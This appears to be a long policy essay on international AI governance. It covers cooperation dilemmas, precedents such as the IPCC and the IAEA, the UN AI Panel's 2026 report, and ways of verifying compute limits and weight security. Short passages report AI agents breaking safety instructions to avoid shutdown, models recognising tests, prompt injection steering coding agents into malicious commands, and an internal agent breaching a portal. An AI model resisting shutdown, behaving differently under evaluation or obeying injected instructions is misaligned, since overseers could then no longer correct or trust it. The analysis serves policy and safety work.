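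Having fewer countries involved can make this worse. Among 190 countries, a government can accept that a neighbour gains a little more from a treaty than it does. If there are only two, and each cares mainly about staying ahead, any relative gain for one is a loss for the other. Both would sign only an agreement that left their relative positions roughly unchanged, which is difficult when one has about five times the other's computing power. The leader would prefer a freeze, while the follower would prefer a cap that let it catch up.

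Rivalry affects some kinds of safety work more than others. Telling a foreign government that an AI agent has broken into its systems, or sharing a method of preventing model theft, changes the balance of power very little, so having few countries involved probably still makes this kind of cooperation easier. It probably does not make a halt to frontier training easier to achieve, unless both governments come to think that winning the race is worth little.

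Barrett similarly recommended separate but linked climate agreements for different gases and industries, each with penalties that suited it, because a single treaty covering all of them is only as strong as its weakest enforcement. For AI, this would mean going ahead with an agreement on incident reports without waiting for the great powers to agree on limits to training.

Penalties would be hard to apply to the two countries that matter most. Barrett doubted that trade restrictions strong enough to enforce a climate treaty would seem credible or legitimate. A pause in frontier AI could easily cost a leading country more than a high carbon price would, so by the logic of the climate club, enforcing the pause would take an even larger penalty. Controlling market access, as aviation and financial regulators already do, is more promising against companies and smaller states.

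Advanced chips are the most obvious thing to withhold from China. The United States already restricts them, so it would induce China to keep to an agreement by offering to sell it more. The chip controls would then work much like the club's tariff, which a country escapes by joining. But Amodei and others want the controls in order to preserve the American lead. If China expects the controls to continue whatever it does, they give it no reason to cooperate.

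The Montreal Protocol suggests making compliance easier instead. Countries gave up CFCs readily once substitutes that did the same job were available, and solar power is having a similar effect on coal. If researchers found safety methods that developers could use with little loss of speed or performance, many companies would adopt them without a treaty, and penalties would be needed only for the rest. This approach doesn't help with a system that nobody knows how to make safe, because the only alternative is to do without it.

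### AI's unknown threshold

The experiments on thresholds are discouraging for AI. Nobody knows at what level of capability a system would escape human control, or whether there is a single such level. The players who failed knew the range in which the threshold lay and that every value in it was equally likely. AI developers know nothing about how likely each possible threshold is, though *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed results on whether people do better when they know the odds. Developers also profit from approaching the threshold, whereas the players could only save money by not paying to avoid it.

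In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, people cooperated much less when they were unsure what threshold would trigger a catastrophe, while uncertainty about its severity had little effect. General warnings that AI could be catastrophic are therefore unlikely to be enough to make governments hold back. Research that linked danger to something measurable, such as how well a model can copy itself to other computers, would be more useful to negotiators than another estimate of how bad the worst case could be. It would probably have to identify the threshold very precisely, and it would have to come before anyone crossed it.

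Governments could also agree on a clearly defined limit, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. But a country that exceeded it might simply end up with a better model, without the catastrophe it would suffer along with everyone else if it crossed a real threshold. The other parties would have to detect and penalize the breach themselves.

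## What can a UN scientific panel do?

In the threshold experiments, groups usually avoided the danger when they knew exactly where the threshold was, but usually failed to when they knew only a wide range. Governments have set up international scientific bodies to narrow this kind of uncertainty about the climate, the ozone layer, wildlife and nuclear fallout. In 2025 the UN General Assembly created one for AI. The older bodies have records long enough to show when governments act on what scientists tell them.

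### How the IPCC works

The best-known of these bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded it in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. It does no research of its own. Its authors assess what other scientists have published about the physical climate, the effects of warming and the ways of limiting it, with a volume on each and a synthesis at the end. Each volume goes through five stages:

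1. Scientists propose an outline, and the member governments agree on it.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors. The IPCC's Bureau, a group of scientists whom the governments elect, chooses among them.
3. The authors write a first draft for other experts to review, then a second for both experts and governments. They have to respond to every comment.
4. Government delegates go through the summary for policymakers line by line until nobody objects. The authors attend, and can reject wording that contradicts their chapters.
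5. The governments accept the full volume without negotiating its text.

The 2021 volume on physical science had 234 authors, who cited more than 14,000 papers and dealt with about 78,000 comments. A whole cycle takes six to seven years, according to *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries.

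The IPCC is cheap to run. Its central budget has usually been between 5 and 10 million Swiss francs a year. Governments contribute voluntarily, and the money mainly covers staff, meetings and travel for people from poorer countries. The IPCC doesn't pay its authors, so the universities and research institutes that employ them bear a much larger cost in staff time. Governments can free ride because funding is voluntary, but the sums are small enough for a few of them to cover. When the United States, long the biggest donor, stopped paying in 2017, France and others paid more. In January 2026 Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC.

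### What line-by-line approval buys

A government that has approved a sentence in a panel's report can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists. At a meeting of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in Madrid in 1995, delegates from Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the finding that people were changing the climate, and participants spent hours choosing an adjective before they settled on a "discernible" human influence. The wording was milder than some of the scientists had proposed, but the oil exporters had accepted it too.

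When governments approve a summary line by line, they can also remove what they most need to discuss. In Berlin in 2014, they cut about three-quarters of the IPCC summary's section on international cooperation, according to Robert Stavins, an economist who helped to lead the chapter behind it. Many of the same governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the time, and did not want the summary to include anything their opponents could use against them. The full chapter kept the material, but far more officials read the summary. If an AI panel needed line-by-line approval from the United States and China, they would probably cut its findings about the race between them first.

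The approval session takes only a week or two of the six or seven years an IPCC assessment lasts. Most of the time goes on outlines, writing and review. Governments asked for a special report on 1.5°C of warming in December 2015 and got it in October 2018, which was fast for the IPCC. An AI body could drop line-by-line approval and still be too slow if it kept the rest of the procedure. Governments can also cause delay outside the approval session, as in 2024 and 2025, when they repeatedly failed to agree on a deadline for the next set of volumes.

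The 1.5°C report is also some of the best evidence that the IPCC changes policy. Britain's official climate advisers drew on it when they recommended a target of net-zero emissions by 2050, which Parliament made law in 2019, and many other countries set similar targets. But the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait, which had approved the report's summary along with other governments, blocked a proposal to "welcome" the report at a UN meeting two months later. The IPCC seems to have helped willing governments choose their goals, but there is little sign that it made reluctant ones cut their emissions.

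### Ozone, biodiversity and radiation

The ozone panels have a more direct link to decisions. The Montreal Protocol requires its members to review its controls at least every four years, based on expert assessments. Three panels write these assessments, covering the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and economics, and governments do not negotiate the text. The technology panel includes engineers from industries that used the chemicals, who know which uses have a workable substitute. Members can then tighten the limits on chemicals that the treaty already covers, by vote if necessary, and the new limits bind all members without further ratification.

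The Montreal Protocol's assessment panels first reported in 1989. In 1990 governments turned a planned 50 per cent cut in CFCs into a phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. No other assessment has such a clear record of governments acting soon after its findings. The panels deserve only part of the credit, because cheap substitutes and the United States' interest in acting made those decisions easier.

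The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), founded in 2012, uses the IPCC's line-by-line approval process but works on a cycle of about three years. In 2019 it estimated that a million species were at risk of extinction. In 2022, governments agreed to protect 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030. Conservation groups had already been campaigning for that target, so it is hard to say how much IPBES contributed. Governments had fully met none of the 20 biodiversity targets they set in 2010, mainly for reasons other than a lack of knowledge.

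The UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR) is in some ways the closest precedent for an AI panel. The General Assembly created it in 1955, when two rival powers led a dangerous technology and fallout from their hydrogen bomb tests was reaching other countries. Scientists from 31 states now sit on it, and the UN's regular budget pays for most of its work. It estimates radiation doses and their effects on health but sets no limits. It probably has its most important influence through other bodies, which use its estimates to write safety standards that national regulators then adopt.

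UNSCEAR's early reports also gave the nuclear powers a common account of what fallout did. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, though they continued underground. Public protest and the Cuban missile crisis had also pushed them towards the agreement. France and China did not sign, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Shared knowledge about fallout may have helped persuade the three signatories to end atmospheric tests, which were the easiest for them to give up, but it did not end the arms race.

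### The UN Panel's mandate and members

The General Assembly established the UN Panel on 26 August 2025, after the Secretary-General's Advisory Body had recommended one. Under its founding resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (UN General Assembly, A/RES/79/325, 2025), 40 experts are to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They must publish one summary report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and can add thematic briefs. They have no power to demand data.

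The resolution also excludes military AI from the Panel's work. A June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), said only that the resolution itself did not cover military uses, but the final version applies this limit to everything the Panel does. A UN scientific body can study military subjects, as UNSCEAR did when it began by studying fallout from weapons tests. The exclusion may have made the Panel easier for military powers to accept, but it also prevents the Panel from assessing one of the main reasons states race to develop AI.

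More than 2,600 people applied or were nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The Secretary-General recommended 40 people, with no more than two of any one nationality or affiliation and no UN employees. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity.

The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but the United States requested one when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members on 12 February 2026. The appointments passed by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 member states did not vote. The United States called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate and competence. Ukraine supported the Panel but feared that an expert nominated by Russia had a conflict of interest. American allies in Europe and Asia voted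 in favour, as did Russia and China (Star Tribune, *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*). The Panel still includes two Americans, as well as two Chinese members.

Candidates have to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest, and members must keep their disclosures up to date. The resolution does not specify which conflicts disqualify someone. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies, and doubts that the Panel can be fully independent of the industry. He also notes that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the Panel, so they passed a vague resolution that leaves out how the Panel should adopt its rules of procedure. At the IPCC and IPBES, a plenary of all member governments sets these rules.

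Governments also wanted to protect the Panel from the UN itself, because UN agencies compete for mandates and donors. Oweke says governments did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw staff from across the UN system. In practice, that office coordinates the secretariat, with rapporteurs from other agencies. The staff who help with drafting answer to the Panel on substance.

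The resolution provides no new money. It tells the Secretary-General to support the Panel within existing resources and invites voluntary contributions, which must be public. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network, an American philanthropic organisation, have contributed so far. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) observes that rich countries and a few foundations still pay for many bodies meant to serve the global South. The Assembly may reconsider the Panel's terms in its 2027–28 session, by which time the Panel will probably have published only two or three reports.

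| Body | Who writes the reports | Do governments approve the wording? | Usual pace | Main funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Volunteer scientists, mostly nominated by governments | Yes, the summary | 6–7 years a cycle | Voluntary, from governments |
| IPBES | Volunteer experts, mostly nominated by governments | Yes, the summary | About 3 years a cycle | Voluntary, mostly from governments |
| Ozone panels | Scientists and industry engineers | No | At least every 4 years | National agencies, employers and the treaty's budget |
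| UNSCEAR | Scientists from 31 states | The committee agrees on it | Reports to the Assembly every year | UN regular budget |
| UN Panel on AI | 40 experts appointed by the Assembly | No | Every year | Existing UN resources and voluntary gifts |

### The Preliminary Report

The members first met in March 2026 and published their Preliminary Report on 1 July. Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who co-chairs the Panel with Yoshua Bengio, said at the launch that they had written it in about a month and a half, according to a United Nations transcript. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that AI capabilities were advancing faster than anyone's ability to measure or govern them. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions meant to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. Private companies produced 91 per cent of notable AI models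 in 2025. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable systems.

Its findings on safeguards are the most important ones for international cooperation:

- Nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems, or a scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.
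- Leading models are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them, so a good result may not reflect how they behave in use.
- Attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts, by hiding instructions in material that the agents read.
- Governments and companies use more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics, but rarely measure whether they work.

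The Panel said it could not establish whether time saved on individual tasks would make whole economies more productive, or what would happen to jobs. Employment among young American workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The Panel also said that how much AI helps people make biological weapons was poorly understood, and that there was little evidence on whether governance instruments work. That lack of evidence matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to accept a costly safety rule.

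The Panel worked quickly and left wider consultation with outside experts until after publication. The summary states that over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, whereas the chapter on the economy dates the comparison from 1940 and limits it to the United States. A slower review would probably have caught this small error.

Ressa described the report as the minimum that all 40 members agreed on, and so as a floor for concern about AI. But according to its disclaimer, the report reflects only a broad consensus, and no member has to endorse every point. Consensus tends to produce cautious reports. In 2007, for example, the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century, but left out possible rapid changes in ice-sheet flow because the research was not yet settled.

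The Panel went beyond describing evidence when it called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for permanent talks between governments, developers and scientists. Bengio said at the launch that policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work, and this one favours the UN, which hosts the Panel. A government that already accuses the UN of overreach could cite it as an example.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

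The Panel's central warning is that governments face what it calls an evidence dilemma. They need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

The severity of the dilemma depends on the chance of disaster and the chance of a timely warning. Suppose that a precaution costs $10 billion and would prevent a disaster that would cost $1,000 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of happening. A government that acts now pays $10 billion, while one that waits pays for the precaution only if evidence of real danger turns up in time, but suffers the disaster if the evidence comes too late. Waiting is cheaper on average only if the warning would come in time in at least 81 per cent of the cases where the danger is real. If the chance of disaster is below 1 per cent, waiting is cheaper on average even if the warning always comes too late.

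Governments faced a similar choice over the ozone layer. They signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole over Antarctica. The first cuts were fairly modest, and the treaty's regular reviews allowed governments to tighten or relax them as they learned more. An AI agreement could also start with small obligations and set a date for reconsidering them. This approach is better suited to harms that build up gradually, as ozone loss did, than to a sudden loss of control over AI, which might happen between two reviews.

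The UN Panel can supply regular assessments, but no treaty obliges anyone to respond to them. It presents its annual report at the Global Dialogue, where governments discuss AI without making binding rules. António Guterres urged governments at the launch not to wait, but he could not require them to act.

### Two reports led by one scientist

Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which came out of Britain's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Thirty nations agreed there to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks of frontier AI. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the full report in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The UK government says that neither governments nor industry influenced the content of the 2025 report. Industry leaders were among those who commented on drafts, but Bengio and the writers decided what to change.

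The International AI Safety Report covers what general-purpose AI can do, the risks it poses and ways of managing them. It goes into more technical detail than the UN Panel has. The UN Panel also covers farming, schools, languages and human rights, and it reports to all 193 UN members. Many of them had no part in the Bletchley process, and the Panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries are outside the major discussions on AI governance.

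On safety, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI draws on the International AI Safety Report, so the two are not independent sources. The Panel cites the report for the evidence dilemma, for the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill, and for the judgement that current governance instruments are insufficient. If two teams worked independently and each had a one in five chance of missing a particular mistake, both would miss it only one time in 25. If the second team took the claim from the first, the chance of the mistake surviving would stay close to one in five.

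Governments should therefore not treat agreement between the International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel's report as independent confirmation. The two reports would be a better check on each other if different people led them and each team reviewed the original research on the most disputed questions, such as how likely a loss of control is. Otherwise, it would make more sense to divide the work. The International AI Safety Report could assess technical risks, and the UN Panel could examine what they mean for countries that don't build frontier AI. That would save time for a fairly small group of experts, many of whom already get more such requests than they can accept.

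### What shared knowledge can change

A trusted assessment can change what governments want to do by correcting their beliefs about the risk. In the next example, two states each choose whether to restrain their AI development or race. If both restrain, each gets 8 and there is no disaster. If both race, each gets 10 unless there is a disaster, which leaves everyone with nothing. If only one races, the chance of disaster is the same, but if there is no disaster, the state that races gets 14 and the other gets 4. The table shows each outcome's average value to a state, depending on how likely the state thinks a disaster is.

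| Believed chance of disaster | Both restrain | Both race | Racing alone | Restraining alone | The game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 | 9 | 12.6 | 3.6 | Deadlock |
| 30% | 8 | 7 | 9.8 | 2.8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | 8 | 5 | 7 | 2 | Stag hunt |

Suppose that both governments put the chance at 10 per cent and a panel persuades them that it is 30 per cent. They now agree that racing is a mistake. But each still does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both will keep racing unless something penalises them for it. The panel has shown them that they have a collective action problem, but it has not solved it.

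If the panel persuades both governments that the chance is 50 per cent, neither wants to race if the other holds back. Each still needs to be at least 75 per cent sure that the other will hold back, and a public report can help because each government knows that the other has read it. Better information can also make cooperation harder. If both governments believed the chance was 50 per cent and the panel showed that it was 30, each would again be tempted to race alone.

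The Panel's report has to persuade both governments. If one puts the risk at 50 per cent and the other at 10, the second will race and the first will have to follow. The IPCC's line-by-line approval would help, because each government would have publicly accepted the same findings. The UN Panel gave that up for speed and independence, and the United States, which hosts most frontier developers, voted against appointing the Panel's members. Agreement between American and Chinese scientists on the Panel is encouraging, but it doesn't commit their governments.

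The Preliminary Report is also too vague for governments to work out which row of the table they are in. It warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which could be true in all three rows. It has no fixed scale of likelihood like the IPCC's, on which "likely" means a chance of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" at least 90 per cent. Experts may disagree too much about AI for the Panel to honestly give a single figure, but it could still publish the range of its members' estimates and explain why they differ.

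Shared knowledge is more immediately useful for coordination. Governments and companies that already want to report incidents or compare test results need common definitions, and the Panel can show which existing definitions work. It can also save small countries the cost of doing their own assessments. The Preliminary Report is itself a public good that is easy to supply, because three governments and a foundation could cover the extra cost for everyone.

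### Evidence inside companies

Most of the evidence about frontier AI is inside the companies that build it. By contrast, climate scientists can measure atmospheric carbon dioxide themselves, and in the 1950s anyone with the right equipment could find radioactive fallout in milk. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that, apart from some disclosures required by law, government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share. The companies also design most of the safety tests for their own models.

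The Medicare breach happened before the report came out, but the Panel could not mention it because OpenAI had not yet found it. The evidence dilemma arises partly because science is slow, but in this case the evidence was in a company's records and nobody had looked.

Members who work for technology companies may know more, but their employers can forbid them to share what they know, and other people may suspect them of protecting those employers. The ozone treaty's technology panel had similar conflicts of interest, but its engineers mostly assessed substitutes that others could test for themselves, so readers did not have to rely on trust.

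Outside evaluators such as METR can see more than the Panel, which synthesises existing research and can therefore use only what remains after companies' redactions. Companies also have little incentive to publish their own failures. The Panel depends on this information, which is a public good, but its reports do not compensate companies for providing it.

National laws are a more promising source. The European Union will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, and Australia plans a similar requirement for AI companies. Regulators could share what they learn with the Panel after removing commercial secrets. But each regulator can demand evidence only from companies within its jurisdiction, and the United States has more power than any other country over most of the companies whose evidence the Panel needs.

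## Could a UN agency inspect AI as the IAEA inspects nuclear material?

The UN Panel can use only the evidence that companies and regulators release. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can do more, because it sends inspectors into reactors, fuel plants and laboratories to check what governments have told it. *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, describes what an AI equivalent might do. It would know where the biggest data centres are, and make sure that chips don't go missing and that nobody carries a model out on a thumb drive. It would also audit the AI systems in those centres against safety and security standards.

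### How the IAEA works

States accepted nuclear inspection as part of an exchange. In 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the IAEA opened in 1957 to spread that technology and to stop states from turning it into weapons. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear material. In return they got access to civilian technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate disarmament. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China kept their weapons and did not have to accept full inspection.

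For other members of the NPT, inspection has five steps:

1. The state declares what nuclear material it has and where, and gives the IAEA the designs of its plants.
2. Each plant keeps accounts of the material that enters and leaves, and the state reports them.
3. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. Under an additional agreement introduced in 1997, which most states have accepted, they can also ask to visit undeclared places and swab surfaces for traces of uranium or plutonium.
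4. The inspectors' findings go to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, explain that 13 seats belong to countries with advanced nuclear technology and that the full membership elects the other 22 for two-year terms, with a balance between regions. No country has a veto on the Board.
5. If the Board finds that a state has broken its obligations, it can refer the case to the UN Security Council. The IAEA cannot impose sanctions on its own.

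The accounting works like a stock check. If a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 490 kg, it should have 210 kg left. If inspectors find only 207 kg, 3 kg is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kg as roughly enough for one bomb and aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within a month. But a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could lose 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, without the loss showing in the accounts, so inspectors also rely on seals and cameras.

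### North Korea and Iran

The IAEA's best-known success in detection came in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the IAEA's samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. When inspectors asked to see two suspected waste sites in February 1993, North Korea refused, and the IAEA's Board referred it to the Security Council on 1 April. China opposed sanctions, and the Council only asked North Korea to reconsider. North Korea left the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, more than 13 years after the inspectors had caught the violation.

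The IAEA at first missed Iran's secret nuclear programme. According to Wasil and colleagues, Iran began the programme in the late 1990s and early 2000s, and an exiled opposition group exposed it in 2002. IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations. Security Council sanctions and long negotiations led to a deal in 2015, under which Iran limited its programme and accepted extensive inspections in exchange for relief from sanctions. The IAEA reported that Iran was complying, but the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran gradually stopped keeping to the limits.

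An AI agency would probably share the weakness the IAEA had in Iran, since inspectors are much better at checking declared sites than at finding hidden ones. The end of the Iran deal also shows that accurate inspection cannot save an agreement that a major power wants to leave.

### What an AI agency would have to check

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) is the main Oxford study of AI verification. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, examines past cooperation between the two countries for lessons. A state can use some verification methods alone, such as satellites, while others, such as resident inspectors, need the other side's consent. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains this distinction for general readers.

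| What to check | Possible now | Needs new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Production and first sale, from makers' records | Tracking a chip for years without visiting it |
| Data centres | Location and rough size of the largest | Finding small or disguised sites |
| Large training runs | What the developer declares, with some inspection | Proof of what the chips computed, without exposing code or data |
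| Tests before release | Results for models that developers hand over | Tests that a model can't recognise as tests |
| Security of model weights | Audits of buildings, staff and networks | Proof that nobody has made a copy |

Chips are the closest thing in AI to plutonium. In some ways they are easier to account for, because inspectors can count them instead of weighing them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making advanced chips involve only one to three companies, while the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. He suggests giving every advanced chip a unique identity in a registry, recording each change of owner, and auditing chips at random.

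But smugglers already move chips in large quantities. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At around $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips. How much this matters depends on where an agreement sets its limit on training. Regulators measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, and many rules have applied extra scrutiny to training runs of 10^26 FLOP or more. At typical efficiency, the smuggled chips would take about 19 months to do that much training, but only six days to do 10^24 FLOP.

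Future chips could report their location or prove what software they are running, a feature called attestation. Gomes favours building attestation into new chips, but most chips already in use would need another form of monitoring until they wore out.

The largest data centres are hard to hide. Belfield expected that by 2030 one might use 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people, and the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines are visible in satellite images. But the 5,000 smuggled chips would need only about 7 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary warehouse. Article V of a draft treaty published alongside *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would therefore require states to gather their AI chips in declared sites. A cluster anywhere else would violate the treaty,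 so inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

Training runs are harder to check than the machines that carry them out. A swab can pick up traces of enriched uranium years after a plant has closed, but a chip that has finished a forbidden training run looks the same as any other. The draft treaty's *Article VII* lists ways to monitor chips while they are running: resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and devices on the chips themselves. Operators would also have to declare what their chips were computing, and the agency could rerun some of that work at its own facility to check the declaration.

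Inspectors could catch cheating by rerunning a random sample of the declared work. If 1 per cent of the declared pieces were false, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The method assumes that the operator kept complete records, that a rerun reliably exposes a false entry and that the declaration covers every chip. To check the last assumption, Belfield mentions sending a cryptographic puzzle to a random chip. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with undeclared work, though the auditor learns nothing about the content of that work. Governments that distrust each other would need to test these methods together before anyone could rely on them.

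Even a perfect record of a chip's activity may not show whether the work was dangerous. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk by a MIRI researcher, concedes that it is difficult to tell benign from dangerous AI work. In reinforcement learning, for example, much of the computation consists of the model attempting tasks, which looks a lot like customers using the model.

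Testing models before release is the part of inspection that already happens, though mostly by agreement with developers. Belfield would eventually let regulators refuse to authorise a risky model. Interest in independent auditing has also become widespread, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by researchers from METR, Apollo Research, the product-testing company UL Solutions and many other organisations, shows. But models increasingly recognise tests, as the UN Panel described, and an international tester would face the same problem. A check at release would also miss internal agents like the one that breached Medicare's portal. Amodei's proposed American law would require companies to assess risks before each training run and before internal use, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

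A good test result can also go out of date within minutes. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. An agency would have to check that the model in use was still the one it had tested, which it could not do for models that anyone can download and change.

Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, would be the hardest thing to safeguard. When someone steals plutonium, the accounts show a gap. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so inspectors could check a company's security but could not detect a theft by taking inventory. In 2024 Belfield reported that no company reached the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research institute, so none could be expected to stop criminal gangs or insiders. Security has probably improved since then. According to UA.News, Anthropic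 said in November 2026 that it was training sensitive models on isolated computers and had fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, nevertheless thinks it entirely possible that China is already stealing weights from American companies. If so, a treaty that covered only training runs would leave out a cheaper way to get a frontier model.

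### Limits that lose their force

A fixed limit on computing power weakens as researchers find more efficient methods. In 2024 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, estimated that the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models was halving about every eight months. If that rate continued, here is what it would take to reach the capability that needed 10^26 FLOP when the limit began:

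| Years after the limit begins | FLOP needed | H100 chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 500 |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10^23 | 60 |

At first, an agency could concentrate on a few enormous buildings. Six years later, it would have to find 60 chips, which could be kept in a back office. It could keep up for a while by lowering the limit by about 65 per cent a year, but each cut would cover many more harmless users and require closer accounting of chips.

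The eight-month figure is an average from a period of rapid growth, and nobody knows whether it would hold under a treaty. Some new methods may work only at a large scale, and a cap would prevent the large experiments that often lead to them. A cap would still delay the most capable systems, because a developer with better methods could do even more with unlimited chips. Belfield admits that large algorithmic improvements, or training spread over many sites, would make his proposals much less compelling. It is safest to assume that a compute limit would give governments several years to find a better solution.

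Governments could restrict AI research, but inspectors cannot measure ideas as they measure nuclear material. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, a party to the convention, ran a large secret weapons programme until defectors exposed it. A ban on AI research would similarly depend on whistleblowers and spies to reveal violations.

### The main proposals

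In 2023, OpenAI's leaders called for an international authority to oversee AI projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Individual countries would decide matters such as what an AI may say. The UN's Advisory Body declined to recommend an international AI agency in 2024. By October 2026, however, more than 30 political leaders had endorsed a call for one, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

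Belfield comes closest to copying the nuclear system. He proposes four institutions:

- National rules that require risk assessments, reports from data centres and approval before release.
- An International AI Agency that would monitor those rules and help countries share the benefits of AI.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, under which only countries that met the agency's standards could import the most advanced chips.
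- A joint project, led by the United States with its allies and companies, to carry out frontier training.

The chip agreement copies the NPT's central exchange, with chips in place of reactors, and gives countries without chip factories a strong reason to admit inspectors. The joint project could undermine that appeal because Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the project's last phase, so China would be accepting inspections while its rivals consolidated their lead.

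That resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, in which the United States proposed international control of all dangerous nuclear work. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 studies, reports one explanation for why the plan failed, that the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent. On the same account, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after both superpowers were vulnerable to each other and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further.

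*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes that a network of national safety institutes, rather than a large new agency, oversee audits of AI developers. Above a computing threshold, developers would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. The network could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. The proposal builds on existing institutions, but a government might not let another government's institute stop work at its own leading company.

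The strictest drafts would halt the work instead of supervising it. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), also at MIRI, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training, restrict dangerous research and keep existing safe applications available. Their ban would start at 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of what Belfield says OpenAI used for GPT-4. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* gives the usual argument for such a ban, that nobody is close to a technical way of controlling AI much smarter than people. On that premise, certifying that a superintelligence project follows good procedures would be of little use. But a ban this strict would need the tightest accounting of chips, because a training run on the 5,000 smuggled chips could pass the threshold within a week.

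A working paper by more than two dozen researchers suggested in October 2026 that factories stop making chips that can train frontier models. Two of the researchers explain in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that factories would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can run existing models but not practically train new ones. The pause might last ten years. Inspectors could then focus more on a few factories than on thousands of data centres, though they would still have to deal with all the training chips sold before the switch.

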